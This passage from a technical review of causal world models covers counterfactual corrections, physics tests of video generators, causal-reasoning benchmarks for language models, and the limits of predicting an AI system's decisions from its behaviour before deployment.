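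The correction helps with later events only if the disturbance persists. When a fault lasted through three consecutive steps, the correction raised success rates from 4–25% to 11–51%. When each step had a new disturbance, it changed success rates by between −4 and 6 percentage points. With no disturbance, it lowered them by 4 to 15 points.

### Where the correction fails

The correction fails when the motor is worn, because the wear breaks the assumption of separate forces. Suppose a boat normally travels 10 m forward at full power and 10 m backward in full reverse. With the motor delivering only 70% of its power, the boat goes 7 m forward, and in reverse it would have gone 7 m backward. The correction treats the missing 3 m as the effect of a current pushing the boat back, so it predicts 13 m backward, which is worse than the ordinary forecast of 10 m.

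When a disturbance scales the command like this, Y(a′) − Y(a) varies in proportion to a′ − a, and Y(a′) varies in proportion to a′. If both commands are random numbers between −1 and 1, the average of (a′ − a)² is 2/3 and the average of a′² is 1/3, so ρ should be 2. The simulations gave 2.01 for the robot hand and 1.97 for the ball and cup. With learned models of the hand, the correction lowered the variance explained from about 41% to about −12%.

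Contacts cause a different problem because a small disturbance may determine whether a robot's pusher touches a block. The same change in command could then have no effect in one event and send the block sliding in another. In a block-pushing task, the correction explained between −44% and 6% of the variance in the block's velocities, even with exact averages from the simulator, while forecasts that ignored the outcome explained 20–39%.

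The choice of coordinates also matters. The cosine of a vehicle's pitch is 0.985 whether its nose points 10° up or 10° down. Raising the nose by 10° changes the cosine to 0.940 in the first case and to 1 in the second, so no single correction can be right for both. For the underwater vehicle, ρ was 0 with the sine of the pitch, which distinguishes up from down, and 1.67 with the cosine. Raw pixels are unsuitable for a similar reason. Adding the difference between two average images to a picture of a boat leaves a dark mark and a blurred copy instead of moving the boat.

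A current that varies from place to place causes less trouble, as long as it changes gradually. ρ was about 0.000002 with eddies 1,000 boat lengths across, but rose to 0.08 at 5 boat lengths and 0.49 at 1.25. How quickly the current changed over time made almost no difference, because the boat would have met the current at the same moments under either heading.

### Physical laws or copies of training cases?

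It is unclear whether video generators learn physical mechanisms at all. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites earlier evaluations in which even larger video models failed to extrapolate basic mechanics beyond their training data and instead imitated the most similar training example. In the paper's own experiments, however, video models contained internal information about whether a scene obeyed physical laws, even when the videos they generated broke the same laws.

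Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, tested this with a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They fine-tuned six existing video generators on 5,206 simulated videos. Each generator received the first frame and the ceiling's movement, and was trained only to match the video, with no loss term for physical laws. The equation of motion gives the right answer for any shaking, and the lamp has no hidden disturbance, so the coupling cannot be wrong here.

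In the most direct test, the researchers kept the first six seconds of a new case and then halved, replaced or stopped the shaking. They counted a generator as following the edit if the change it produced was positively correlated with the true change and its error was less than half the size of the true change. Wan, the generator with the most accurate motion, followed 60 of 63 edits. Four others each followed between 53 and 63, and the sixth, SANA, followed 27.

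A subtler test examined whether the generators reproduce the effect of a swing's size on its period. A real pendulum takes about 7% longer per swing at 60° than at 10°. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos, so a generator could predict those videos well while reproducing almost none of it. Given two seconds of a swing, five of the six generators reproduced the effect. To check that they were not copying the rhythm of those two seconds, the researchers replaced them with a swing whose period did not depend on its size. On a scale where 1 is the full effect and 0 is none, the effect in the generated videos fell by only 0.02 to 0.20.

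Wan also handled pendulums outside its training range. It was trained on lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 m and tested on lengths including 0.70 and 1.76 m. Copying the nearest training case would have produced errors of 14–17%, but Wan's median error was at most 6.3%.

A model can predict familiar kinds of video accurately and still fail to extrapolate. Li and colleagues trained two smaller models from scratch, and their errors on familiar kinds of video were about half of Wan's. But they extrapolated to the new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan did so in all 36. When a scene contained three hanging objects, the smaller models merged them into one, as in the training videos, which always showed a single object in the center.

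These results are more encouraging than those for the transformer that forecast orbits without learning Newton's law, but the two tests differ. Li and colleagues count a law as learned if new videos obey it. The orbit experiments tested whether a network could use the law for a new task, and the pendulum generators were not tested this way.

Generators without such training do much worse. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) gave three older open models a first frame and a text prompt describing a physical setting, such as gravity on the Moon or Jupiter. They tracked the object in each generated video and calculated the physical value its motion implied. The same procedure recovered the true values almost perfectly from simulator videos.

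The generated motion depended more clearly on the random seed, the number that fixes a model's noise, than on the gravity requested in the prompt. With one seed, objects in CogVideoX videos fell at about 11.4 m/s² whether the prompt called for 5, 15 or a value in between. With another seed, they fell at about 7.1 m/s². This pattern fits neither imitation of the nearest training case nor a single default such as Earth's gravity. Keeping the seed and changing the prompt is an obvious way to generate a counterfactual, but here it would make gravity appear to have no effect.

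The evidence is thin, however. The study covered 18 combinations of model and physical quantity, and ten produced no measurable motion. The researchers could estimate the response to the request in only five, and only one of those estimates was precise enough to rule out a small response. A model might also represent gravity correctly but fail to connect it with the words of a prompt. Khanbayov and Kurban partly addressed this by giving one model two frames from the fall itself, and in every measurable video the object then hardly fell.

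Judging how realistic a video looks cannot replace these measurements. An AI model that rated the videos for plausibility gave its top score to one in which the tracked motion became noise, and its lowest score to a clean fall. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* likewise warns that a model that generates very realistic video can be unreliable for control if it loses track of hidden states or of what an intervention means.

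### Separating a wrong state from a wrong law

A generated video can go wrong because the model has the wrong mechanism or because it applies the right one to the wrong state. Li and colleagues separated these causes in generators that produce video two seconds at a time, each time continuing from the last two seconds of their own output. Replacing those two seconds with true frames removed 61–76% of the accumulated error in the lamp's horizontal position, so most of that error came from a wrong starting state.

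A block that rocks and hits the floor should lose some speed at each impact. In the generated videos, it lost only 31% as much as it should have. Starting from true frames reduced the block's overall position error by about a fifth, but the speed loss was still less than half the true amount. A more accurate path can therefore hide an equation that is still wrong.

The main failures can be sorted by the four faults of a causal model:

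| Failure | Fault | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Objects ignore the requested gravity | Wrong arrows (one is missing) | The fall varies with the seed but not detectably with the request |
| Impacts take too little speed from the block | Wrong equation | The error remains when the model starts from true frames |
| The correction fails for worn motors, contacts and folded coordinates | Wrong coupling | It fails even when the average predictions are exact |
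| Driving videos leave out the emerging vehicle | Wrong question to the model | Evidence from the recording restores most of the event |

Li and colleagues tested the generators on a lamp released from 60°. When Hunyuan, another of the six, received only a single frame, the lamp in its videos hung motionless in mid-air. When it received two seconds of a true swing ending in the same position, the lamp swung normally. Hunyuan could generate the swing, and the question was reasonable, but it failed to infer the lamp's state from one frame. This failure doesn't match the others exactly, but it is closest to the driving failure because both occur at abduction, the step of inferring the state from evidence. The driving models, however, never received the evidence they needed.

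Few of these experiments test causal arrows between objects. The driving benchmark excludes them by design, because the other road users follow scripts whatever the car does. Given more than a second or so, a real pedestrian might stop because the car slowed down. A method that carries over the recorded pixels would leave out this arrow from the car to the pedestrian and show the pedestrian still walking, and the benchmark would count that as correct.

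## What tests of language models find

Written accounts often state that one event caused another, while a video can only show the events, such as a pedestrian stopping as a car slows down. Language models learn by predicting text, so they may learn correct causal models from the people who wrote it, or they may only learn to repeat what those people wrote.

### Does more text cure causal confusion?

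Larger models and more data may not be enough if the data leave out a cause. Suppose that on days when a man wears shorts, he buys ice cream 90% of the time if it is sunny and 25% of the time if it is not. The model's data include his clothes and purchases but not the weather. In a city where 80% of his shorts days are sunny, he buys ice cream on 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.25 = 77% of them. In a city where 20% are sunny, he buys it on 38%. A model trained equally on both cities does best by predicting 57.5%, which is wrong in each, and more data of this kind will not help. The model may also imply that giving him shorts would make him want ice cream. The problem becomes more serious when developers let such a model choose actions, because its actions create situations missing from its training data.

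This example leaves out much of what text contains. Other passages may mention sunscreen, the month or the name of the city, and a large network could infer the weather from them. Text also records causal knowledge that people have already worked out. A language model can learn from books that the moon causes the tides, as most people do. Text also includes the results of interventions, because scientists publish their experiments. Since the training data are not purely observational, the causal hierarchy theorem does not rule out that a language model learns the effects of actions.

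Scale might also help because storing the causes behind coincidences takes less capacity than storing a separate rule for each one, so training might increasingly favor the causes. But the link between wearing shorts and eating ice cream still helps a model predict text, even if the model also represents the sun as the cause of both. A network could well learn both the link and the cause, and it would then be unclear which one determines its answer.

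Developers can also fine-tune a model on the results of its own actions, which adds interventions to its training data. Whether this is enough depends on how they do it. Training it further on records from a new setting may only replace one set of correlations with another, and an agent that learns by acting can still reinforce an error about actions it never takes.

### Reciting causes and finding them

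Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models cannot be causal, even if they sometimes seem to be. They say models can seem causal because a statement of a causal fact can itself be data. For example, the sentence "rain causes traffic jams" appears in text near other sentences about rain, and a model can learn that pattern like any other correlation. They use the term "meta SCM" for a structural causal model whose variables encode causal facts about other such models. They conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, its training text reflected correlations from a meta SCM. The model would then be reciting knowledge like a parrot. Their experiments suggested that the models of 2023 were weak parrots.

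A language model that only repeats what it has read can give correct answers to causal questions, but it is no use when nobody has written the answer down. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Chi and colleagues in which performance dropped sharply on causal questions newer than the models' training data.

A model could also learn from text how to find answers that the text does not contain. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) provides evidence that a system trained only on records can acquire strategies for experimenting, then use them once it is able to act. Explanations helped. Records of mechanics who disconnect one part at a time, and who say why, might teach a system to do the same with an unfamiliar machine. According to the paper, fine-tuning through interaction should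 produce more robust strategies than passive training alone. The paper leaves open whether the results would hold without the simplifying assumptions of its experiments.

### Questions about A, B and C

Tests can make it harder for a model to recite memorized answers by using variables that have no meaning. Each question in Corr2Cause, a benchmark that Jin and colleagues published in 2024, lists correlations and a causal claim, and the model must decide whether the claim follows from them. A simple question of this kind might read: "A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A and B are independent. There are no other variables. Does A cause C?"

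Because A and B are independent, no arrow links them directly, so each must have its own link with C. These two links can point in four ways:

- A → C → B
- A ← C ← B
- A ← C → B
- A → C ← B

Under the faithfulness assumption, A and B would be correlated in the first three graphs. Only the fourth fits, so A does cause C.

If one statement is changed so that A and B are correlated but become independent once C is known, the first three graphs fit and the fourth does not. A causes C in only one of those three, so the claim no longer follows. The two questions have almost the same wording but opposite answers, so a model that relies on the wording will get one of them wrong.

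Alderete and colleagues report that the original study found that seventeen models, including GPT-4, performed near chance on this benchmark. Fine-tuned models did not generalise when the distribution of questions changed. These scores predate the widespread use of models that write out long chains of reasoning, so they are now mostly of historical interest.

### Two possible causes of a slow journey

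Another kind of question tests abduction, the step of inferring the hidden circumstances. The commuter's tunnel journey is slow if there is bad traffic in town or an accident in the tunnel. Each happens independently on half of all mornings. After a slow journey, the chance that there was an accident is 2/3. If she then learns that traffic was bad in town, the chance of an accident falls back to 1/2, because the traffic already accounts for the delay. Psychologists call this "explaining away".

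Someone who fails to revise the chance of an accident will get counterfactuals wrong. If the town's traffic had been good that morning, the tunnel would have been clear with probability 1/2. Someone who still puts the chance of an accident at 2/3 will put the probability of a clear tunnel at 1/3.

Explaining away means judging one possible cause of an observed effect less likely after learning that another is present. People tend to do this too little. They also tend to treat two independent causes as related when they know nothing about the effect. Dettki, Lake and colleagues compared people with four models on both kinds of judgment in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025). GPT-4o and Claude came closest to the correct pattern, while Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5 did not explain away. All four models treated independent causes as related to some extent, though Claude did so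 the least.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) extended the comparison to more than 20 models and 11 tasks. Most of the models showed neither of the human biases. They applied the stated rules more strictly, whereas people seemed to allow for unmentioned causes. This strictness makes the models better at the tasks, but it could be a disadvantage in real situations, where a journey, for example, may be slow for a reason the rules leave out.

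### Which objects switch on the machine?

None of these questions requires a model to gather evidence. Developmental psychologists study how children gather evidence using a "blicket detector", a machine that turns on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. In some games any one blicket is enough, and in others all of them must be on the machine at once. The player has to find out which objects are blickets and which rule applies. A model cannot recall the answer from its training text, because the answer changes from game to game.

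GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the blicket test into a text game. The model reads a description of a room with a machine and several objects, and it types commands to put objects on the machine or take them off. After exploring, it answers true-or-false questions about which objects are blickets, the ones that can turn the machine on. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, reliably found the rule when any one blicket was enough but did less well when the machine needed several. This bias appeared across model families, sizes and prompts, and performance fell further as the task became more complex.

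The researchers also gave the models a completed record of trials to interpret, copied from an experiment with people. Object A alone leaves the machine off, and so does object B. A and C together turn it on, and it stays on when someone adds B. Nobody tries C alone, so C may be enough to turn the machine on, or the machine may need both A and C. If A had not been there, the machine would still have turned on under the first explanation but not under the second.

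Both explanations predict every result in the record with certainty, so by Bayes' rule the record does not change the odds between them. A model that starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of "any one is enough" will keep those odds and predict that the machine would have turned on without A. GX-Chen and colleagues found that the models' answers resembled those of adults, who also favor "any one is enough", more than those of children.

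The researchers reduced the bias without retraining the model. Their method prompts it for possible explanations, discards duplicates and gives the rest equal weight, regardless of the model's initial odds. The model then chooses the action that should eliminate the most explanations, updates the list based on the result, and repeats. In the example above, it would put only C on the machine. With eight objects and enough different explanations at the start, the agents did as well when the machine needed all the blickets to turn on as when it needed only one.

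### Results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, tested six models on a version with four objects, two of which were causal. Each model played 24 games under each of two rules, and 102 adults played one game each, split evenly between the rules. A player solved a game by naming exactly the causal objects and the right rule.

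| Share of games solved | Either object is enough | Both objects are needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek chat | 46% | 4% |
| Adults | 94% | 67% |

Most of the models still show a large gap between the two rules, but GPT-5 failed only twice. It did better than the adults as a group, and in the games it solved where both objects were needed, it used about as many tests as they did (10.4 on average, compared with 11.2). Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally remain below the top human players when both objects are needed, but they define top players as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy.

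They also suggest that a rule requiring both objects takes more evidence to establish, though this depends on how the player experiments. With four objects, there are 16 possible sets of causal objects and two possible rules, which makes 32 explanations. Suppose objects 1 and 2 are causal and the player tests each object alone. If either is enough, the machine turns on for 1 and 2 but not for 3 and 4, which leaves only one explanation. If the machine needs both, it stays off every time, which leaves 13 explanations, including the two in which no object has any effect.

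A player could instead put all the objects on the machine except one, leaving out each in turn. These four tests identify the rule if both objects are needed, but leave 11 possible explanations if either object is enough. Neither rule is much harder than the other in itself, but the one that needs both objects is harder for players who start with single objects, as the adults typically did.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard game, under both rules, in experiments by Alderete and colleagues at the company Amigo AI. Unlike the researchers in the 2025 study, they told the model in advance that both rules were possible, which may have helped it avoid the bias. They then made the task harder by changing the rule during the game. At first the machine needs objects A and B to turn on. After it has turned on three times, the rule changes without warning, and C alone is enough.

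The model solved 96 of 110 such games. In 12 of its 14 failures, it answered right after the third activation, before it could have seen any evidence of a change. It solved 79 of the 81 games in which it activated the machine again under the new rule. These figures suggest that the model could often revise the kinds of explanation it considered when its tests exposed the change, although the paper opens by claiming that current agents lack this ability.

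A new rule that required three objects was harder. In one set of games with this rule, the model was right in 80% of the games where it saw evidence of the change. The researchers raised this to 100% with software that guides the model through the stages of an investigation and alerts it to a possible rule change. The same software made little difference with the easier rule, where the model solved 98 of 110 games with it and 96 without it.

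### Tests that a wrong guess will pass

An agent may also fail to correct a wrong causal model because it chooses tests that the model is bound to pass. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues studied this in *Failing to Falsify* (2026), using a game from a 1960 psychology experiment. The player learns that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and proposes other triples to find out the rule.

Suppose the rule is "increasing numbers" and the player guesses "even numbers that go up by two". Every triple that fits the guess, such as 8-10-12, gets a yes because it is increasing, so testing these triples can't reveal the mistake. A triple that doesn't fit the guess, such as 1-2-3, also gets a yes, which shows that the guess is too narrow. If the true rule were narrower than the guess, triples that fit the guess could reveal the mistake.

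All eleven models in the study proposed more triples that fitted their guess than triples that didn't. Prompts that encouraged them to look for counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the six models that reason at length before answering. Among the other five, one prompt raised the average from 19% to 25% and another lowered it to 13%.

Success also depends on more than looking for counterexamples. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B solved 41% of games instead of 33%, even though a smaller share of the triples it proposed did not fit its guess.

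Jhaveri and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on records of tests the models had run with one of the prompts. The fine-tuned models did better at the number game without the prompt. They also improved on the blicket task, which was not in the training, though not as much as when they were given the prompt. This supports the idea that a model can learn to experiment from records alone.

### What the machine leaves out

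The blicket task avoids many of the difficulties that lead to wrong causal models. The agent chooses which objects go on the machine, so no hidden cause can affect both its choice and the result. In the standard version, nothing hidden affects the machine's response either, so an agent that knows the rule can answer every counterfactual question about a past test. Good results on this task are evidence that a model can find causes by experiment, but they don't show how it would handle confounders in data it did not collect.

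In one version of the test by Alderete and colleagues, the right pair of objects turned the machine on only 70% of the time. Success rates were between 73% and 77% with or without the additional software. An agent that tried each pair only once would reject the right pair 30% of the time, so too little repetition may explain some of the failures. The agent still only had to name the objects and the rule. Whether the machine would have turned on in a particular test with different objects also depends on the coupling, which the experiment did not examine.

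The newest models in these device experiments, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so it is unclear how later models would do on the harder versions. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark of games with selection bias, measurement error and hidden confounders, three problems that they say earlier benchmarks for AI scientists did not explicitly include. A blicket game could have selection bias if, for example, an agent received only the records of tests in which the machine turned on. If either of two objects can turn it on, those records could show a negative correlation between the objects even if each was placed on the machine independently of the other.

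## Can a wrong causal model be detected before deployment?

Researchers who give a language model the blicket test can mark its answers because they know which objects turn the machine on. Someone who has to approve a medical system or a self-driving car rarely has such an answer key. They have to judge what the system will do in other conditions from its behaviour in training and in a limited number of tests. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an evaluator can learn from that behaviour.

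### Two internal models behind the same behaviour

Bellot and colleagues assume that a system behaves as if it had a structural causal model and always chose the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The system need not store such a model anywhere. They call it grounded in an environment if its internal model correctly predicts the effects of all its own decisions there. In symbols,

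P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d,

where V stands for all the variables, P_d for their true probabilities after decision d, and P̂_d for their probabilities according to the internal model. A system that has tried all its options many times in training might well be grounded. The hospital agent that never treats anyone is not, because it underestimates how many treated patients would recover.

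Grounding covers the system's own decisions but not other changes to the environment. In an example from the paper, a medical system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which has two levels, and on hidden circumstances such as fitness, which divide the patients into five equally common types. The table shows who recovers in training. It also shows who would recover if a second drug fixed everyone's blood pressure at level 1, according to two possible internal models.

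| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Training, treatment 0 | Training, treatment 1 | Second drug, model A, treatment 0 | Second drug, model A, treatment 1 | Second drug, model B, treatment 0 | Second drug, model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Level 0 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
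| 4 | Level 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recovery rate | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models reproduce the training results exactly, so a system with either one is grounded and prefers treatment 1, and its training record can't show which model it has. Once patients take the second drug, treatment 1 is better according to model A (0.8 against 0.2), but treatment 0 is better according to model B (0.8 against 0.4). If A is true and the system has B, it will switch these patients to treatment 0, and 20% of them will recover instead of 80%.

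The models differ only for patients of types 2, 3 and 5. Patients of types 1 and 4 already have blood pressure at level 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them and their outcomes can be predicted from the training data.

### Which decisions an evaluator can rule out

The same division gives the limits of what the evaluator can predict. The preference gap is the expected utility of one decision minus that of another, according to the system's internal model. Here, the gap is the difference between two recovery rates when everyone takes the second drug.

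The 40% of patients who are already at level 1 contribute 0.4 to the recovery rate of treatment 1 and 0.2 to that of treatment 0. The data don't show what would happen to the other 60%. If none of them would recover with treatment 1 and all of them would with treatment 0, the recovery rate of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0 is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. Model B is a case of this kind. If all of them would recover with treatment 1 and none with treatment 0, the difference is (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8. As far as the evaluator can tell, the system might therefore rate treatment 1 anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than treatment 0, and might choose either.

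Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for ruling a decision out. It takes a simple form if the system observes nothing before deciding and its decision does not affect blood pressure. Let p be the share of patients who are already at the level that the drug will impose, and let s₁ and s₀ be their recovery rates with the two treatments. The evaluator can rule out treatment 0 if and only if

p(s₁ − s₀) > 1 − p.

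The left side is the known advantage of treatment 1, and the right side is the most that the remaining patients could subtract from it. In the example, p is 0.4, s₁ is 1 and s₀ is 0.5, so the two sides are 0.2 and 0.6. If 80% of patients had been at level 1 with the same recovery rates, the sides would have been 0.4 and 0.2, and the system would have chosen treatment 1 whatever its internal model. The condition cannot hold if p is 1/2 or less. Training behaviour is therefore least informative about situations that seldom arose in training, which are often the ones that worry an evaluator most. Even when the condition holds, the evaluator learns only that this choice does not depend on the system's model, which may still be wrong.

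Theorem 2 covers systems that are grounded in several environments. Suppose the second drug will hold both blood pressure and heart rate at set levels, and that 80% of patients are already at the set level for each, independently of the other. Then 64% are at the set level for both. If treatment 1 leads by 0.5 among those patients, the lowest possible gap is 0.64 · 0.5 − 0.36 = −0.04, and the evaluator narrowly fails to rule out treatment 0. Suppose the system is also grounded in a test environment where only blood pressure is held at its set level. If treatment 1 still leads by 0.5 there among the 80% whose heart rate is at the set level, the lowest possible gap rises to 0.8 · 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the evaluator can rule out treatment 0. Adding environments never widens the range of possible gaps. But the system has to be grounded in each of them, so a trial whose results only the evaluator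 knows does not help predict the system's behavior.

If nobody can describe the coming change, the evaluator cannot rule anything out. Suppose that a hospital in another region reports only that blood pressure depends on different things there. Some patients might recover with a given treatment only at level 0, and others only at level 1, so the treatment could fail all of them or work for all of them, depending on which level the change gave each patient. Theorem 3 shows that any training data are compatible with internal models in which the gap in favor of treatment 1 is as low as −1 or as high as 1. A little information about the change narrows this range. If the evaluator and the system both know that 90% of the new patients will have blood pressure at level 1, the gap among those patients cannot be lower than about −0.55.

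These limits assume a perfectly grounded system that pursues exactly the utility the evaluator measures, and weaker assumptions make prediction harder. When Bellot and colleagues let the system's internal probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation (a standard measure of distance between distributions), a random search found gaps as low as −0.55 and −0.88, instead of −0.4 and −0.8. If the system has learned to pursue a proxy for health that is present in at least 90% of the cases where the patient is healthy, the limits are −0.64 and −0.82.

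Knowing the causal graph can help an evaluator determine the gap. If blood pressure and recovery had no common cause, fixing everyone's blood pressure at level 1 would give the same recovery rates as those of patients already at that level. Those rates are 1 and 0.5, so the gap would be exactly 0.5. But the evaluator would have to know that both the real process and the system's internal model lack the common cause.

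Richens and Everitt's theorems do not contradict this, because their observer sees an agent's choices under a large set of shifts. Similarly, an evaluator who could watch the medical system treat patients on the second drug would see which treatment it picks. The bounds matter for changes that nobody thought to test or that would be too dangerous to test. An evaluator could also ask a language model what it would do, but Bellot and colleagues exclude such answers because it is not obvious that they match its behavior.

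### Fairness according to the system's own model

A bank's score for a religious minority could be fair or unfair depending on whether religion affects income. An evaluator might hope to find out at least whether the bank's system is fair according to its own internal model. For applicants from group z₀ and a given decision d, Bellot and colleagues define the counterfactual fairness gap as

Υ = E[Y_{d,z₁} | z₀] − E[Y_d | z₀],

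where Y is a utility between 0 and 1. The first term is the average these applicants would have had as members of group z₁, according to the internal model, and the second is the average they actually have.

Suppose the actual average is 0.7. No record shows how the same people would have fared in the other group, so the first term could be anything from 0 to 1, and Υ could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Theorem 5 proves that observing the system's behaviour never narrows this range. The range always has a width of 1 and includes 0, so an evaluator can never show from behaviour alone that the system's model implies unfairness, or that it is close to fair. Other definitions of fairness are easier to check, such as those based on direct discrimination, which compares two interventions that change the group and hold every other variable fixed. Behaviour does limit the values that direct discrimination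 can take.

### Counting the questions that a graph gets wrong

Some systems have an explicit causal graph, which an evaluator can compare with the true graph when that is known, as in a simulation. The obvious score is the structural Hamming distance, the number of pairs of variables whose arrow differs. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, propose counting wrong predictions about interventions instead. The structural intervention distance is the number of ordered pairs of variables for which the learned graph can lead to a wrong prediction of how the second would respond if somebody set the first, even with unlimited observational data.

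Suppose a learned graph reverses the arrow from the pressure in a pipe to the needle of its gauge. The graph then wrongly predicts that bending the needle changes the pressure and that changing the pressure does not move the needle. The structural intervention distance is 2 because both predictions are wrong, and the Hamming distance is 1 because only one arrow is.

The difference between the two scores grows with the graph. Peters and Bühlmann give an example with five variables, restated here with medical names. Weight affects blood pressure, and both affect diseases of the heart, the kidneys and the eyes. A learned graph with an additional arrow between two of the diseases gets none of the 20 questions wrong, because the data would show that the extra arrow makes no difference. A learned graph that reverses the arrow between weight and blood pressure gets eight wrong:

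- the effects of weight and blood pressure on each other (two questions)
- the effects of blood pressure on the three diseases, because the analyst no longer adjusts for weight, their common cause (three)
- the effects of weight on the three diseases, because the analyst now adjusts for blood pressure, through which part of the effect passes (three)

Each graph differs from the true one by a single arrow, so the Hamming distance is 1 for both.

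Graphs that fit the same records can also differ widely in their distance from the true graph. If the truth is the chain X → Z → Y, the equivalent graph X ← Z → Y gives wrong answers to three of the six questions, and the reversed chain gives wrong answers to all six. Many algorithms that learn graphs from data return the whole set of equivalent graphs. An evaluator can then report the lowest and highest distance in the set, which are 0 and 6 in this example.

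A low score is still limited evidence. The distance does not account for equations or couplings, and it counts a question as wrong whether the error would be large or tiny in the system at hand. Extra arrows do not raise the score, so a graph that links every variable to every later one in the right causal order scores a perfect 0, although fitting it well might take far more data than is available. The distance from one graph to another can also differ from the distance back. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) shows that averaging the two directions does not produce a proper distance, because the direct distance between two graphs can still exceed the total distance through a third. The main practical obstacle is that computing the score requires the true graph, so it is more useful for comparing learning methods on known examples than for approving a system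 whose environment nobody fully understands.

### What each kind of test can reveal

Most evaluators don't have the true causal graph. The table compares four kinds of test by the faults each could reveal if it were large enough and well run.

| Test | Wrong arrows | Wrong equation | Wrong coupling | Wrong question to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction | Only if the graph does not fit the records | Only where there are records | No | No |
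| Test under intervention | Yes, for the variables changed | Yes, at the settings tried | No | No |
| Paired simulator runs | Yes, if the simulator's arrows are right | Yes, if its equations are right | Yes, if its coupling is right | Yes |
| Inspection of internal representations | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only if someone knows the right coupling | No |

Held-out prediction tests a system on records that it did not see in training but that come from the same source as its training data. The pneumonia models passed this test even though they had learned the asthma rule.

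Intervention tests change something and compare the result with the system's prediction. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) does this by shifting one property of one object in a scene by a set amount. The prediction should change only where the shift has an effect. If nudging one ball alters the predicted path of a ball it never touches, the model contains a false causal link between them.

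The choice of test interventions matters because a system with many local rules could pass a test that resembles its training. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) recommends excluding some interventions from training, and testing changes to objects and hidden states as well as actions, including their delayed effects. It predicts that models without separate parts for separate objects will handle familiar changes of action but do much worse with new objects and delayed effects.

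Scoring such a test takes some care. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) defines robustness to intervention as

R = E[ 1{ d(ŝ, s) < ε } ],

the share of imposed actions for which the predicted next state ŝ lies within a distance ε of the true one, s. If hidden disturbances affect the outcome, even a perfect model can score badly. A boat that is equally likely to land anywhere from 0 to 1 will land within 0.1 of the best possible guess only 20% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs to know the best attainable score before treating a low one as evidence of a wrong model.

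Paired simulator runs, such as those in the driving benchmark, replay an event with a different action and the same hidden disturbance. The same paper scores them by the average distance between the predicted and the true counterfactual state,

E[ d(s^{a′}, ŝ^{a′}) ].

Only paired runs can catch a wrong coupling by comparing answers. Suppose the boat would have landed at the same point U under either action, but the model's answer for the other action is 1 − U. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that no factual test can expose this error. In paired runs, however, the model's average error is 0.5, while ignoring the observed outcome and always answering 0.5 would give an average error of only 0.25.

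Looking inside the system exposed the asthma rule, but only because people already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In a large neural network, the evaluator first has to find the relevant part, and can then test only for a structure that someone has thought to specify, as with the inductive bias probe.

In the medical example, editing the system's internal representations may not reveal which causal model it has. Suppose an evaluator finds where the system represents a patient's blood pressure and changes it from level 0 to level 1. If this has the same effect as a reading of level 1, the system will choose treatment 1 whether it has model A or model B, because patients who are naturally at level 1 do better with treatment 1 in both models. To tell the models apart, the evaluator would have to edit a representation of blood pressure that a drug is holding at level 1. A system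 that never encountered such patients may not have such a representation.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, propose an audit that needs less interpretation. It measures how well a model's internal representation separates the futures that different interventions produce, even when the observations look alike. Across five classes of model that they trained from scratch, this score correlated with planning success at 0.94 or higher. If each class contributed only one data point, a correlation of 0.94 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to almost 1. The audit also needs labels that record which intervention led to which outcome. These labels contain only one outcome per event, so the audit could flag a representation that is useless for planning but not a wrong coupling.

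### When the simulator is wrong as well

Paired runs fill the most cells in the table, but all of those cells depend on the simulator's own causal model. If engineers fitted both the simulator and the AI system to braking records from city driving, both might predict a braking distance of 64 m at 100 km/h. They would agree even though a real car would need 100 m.

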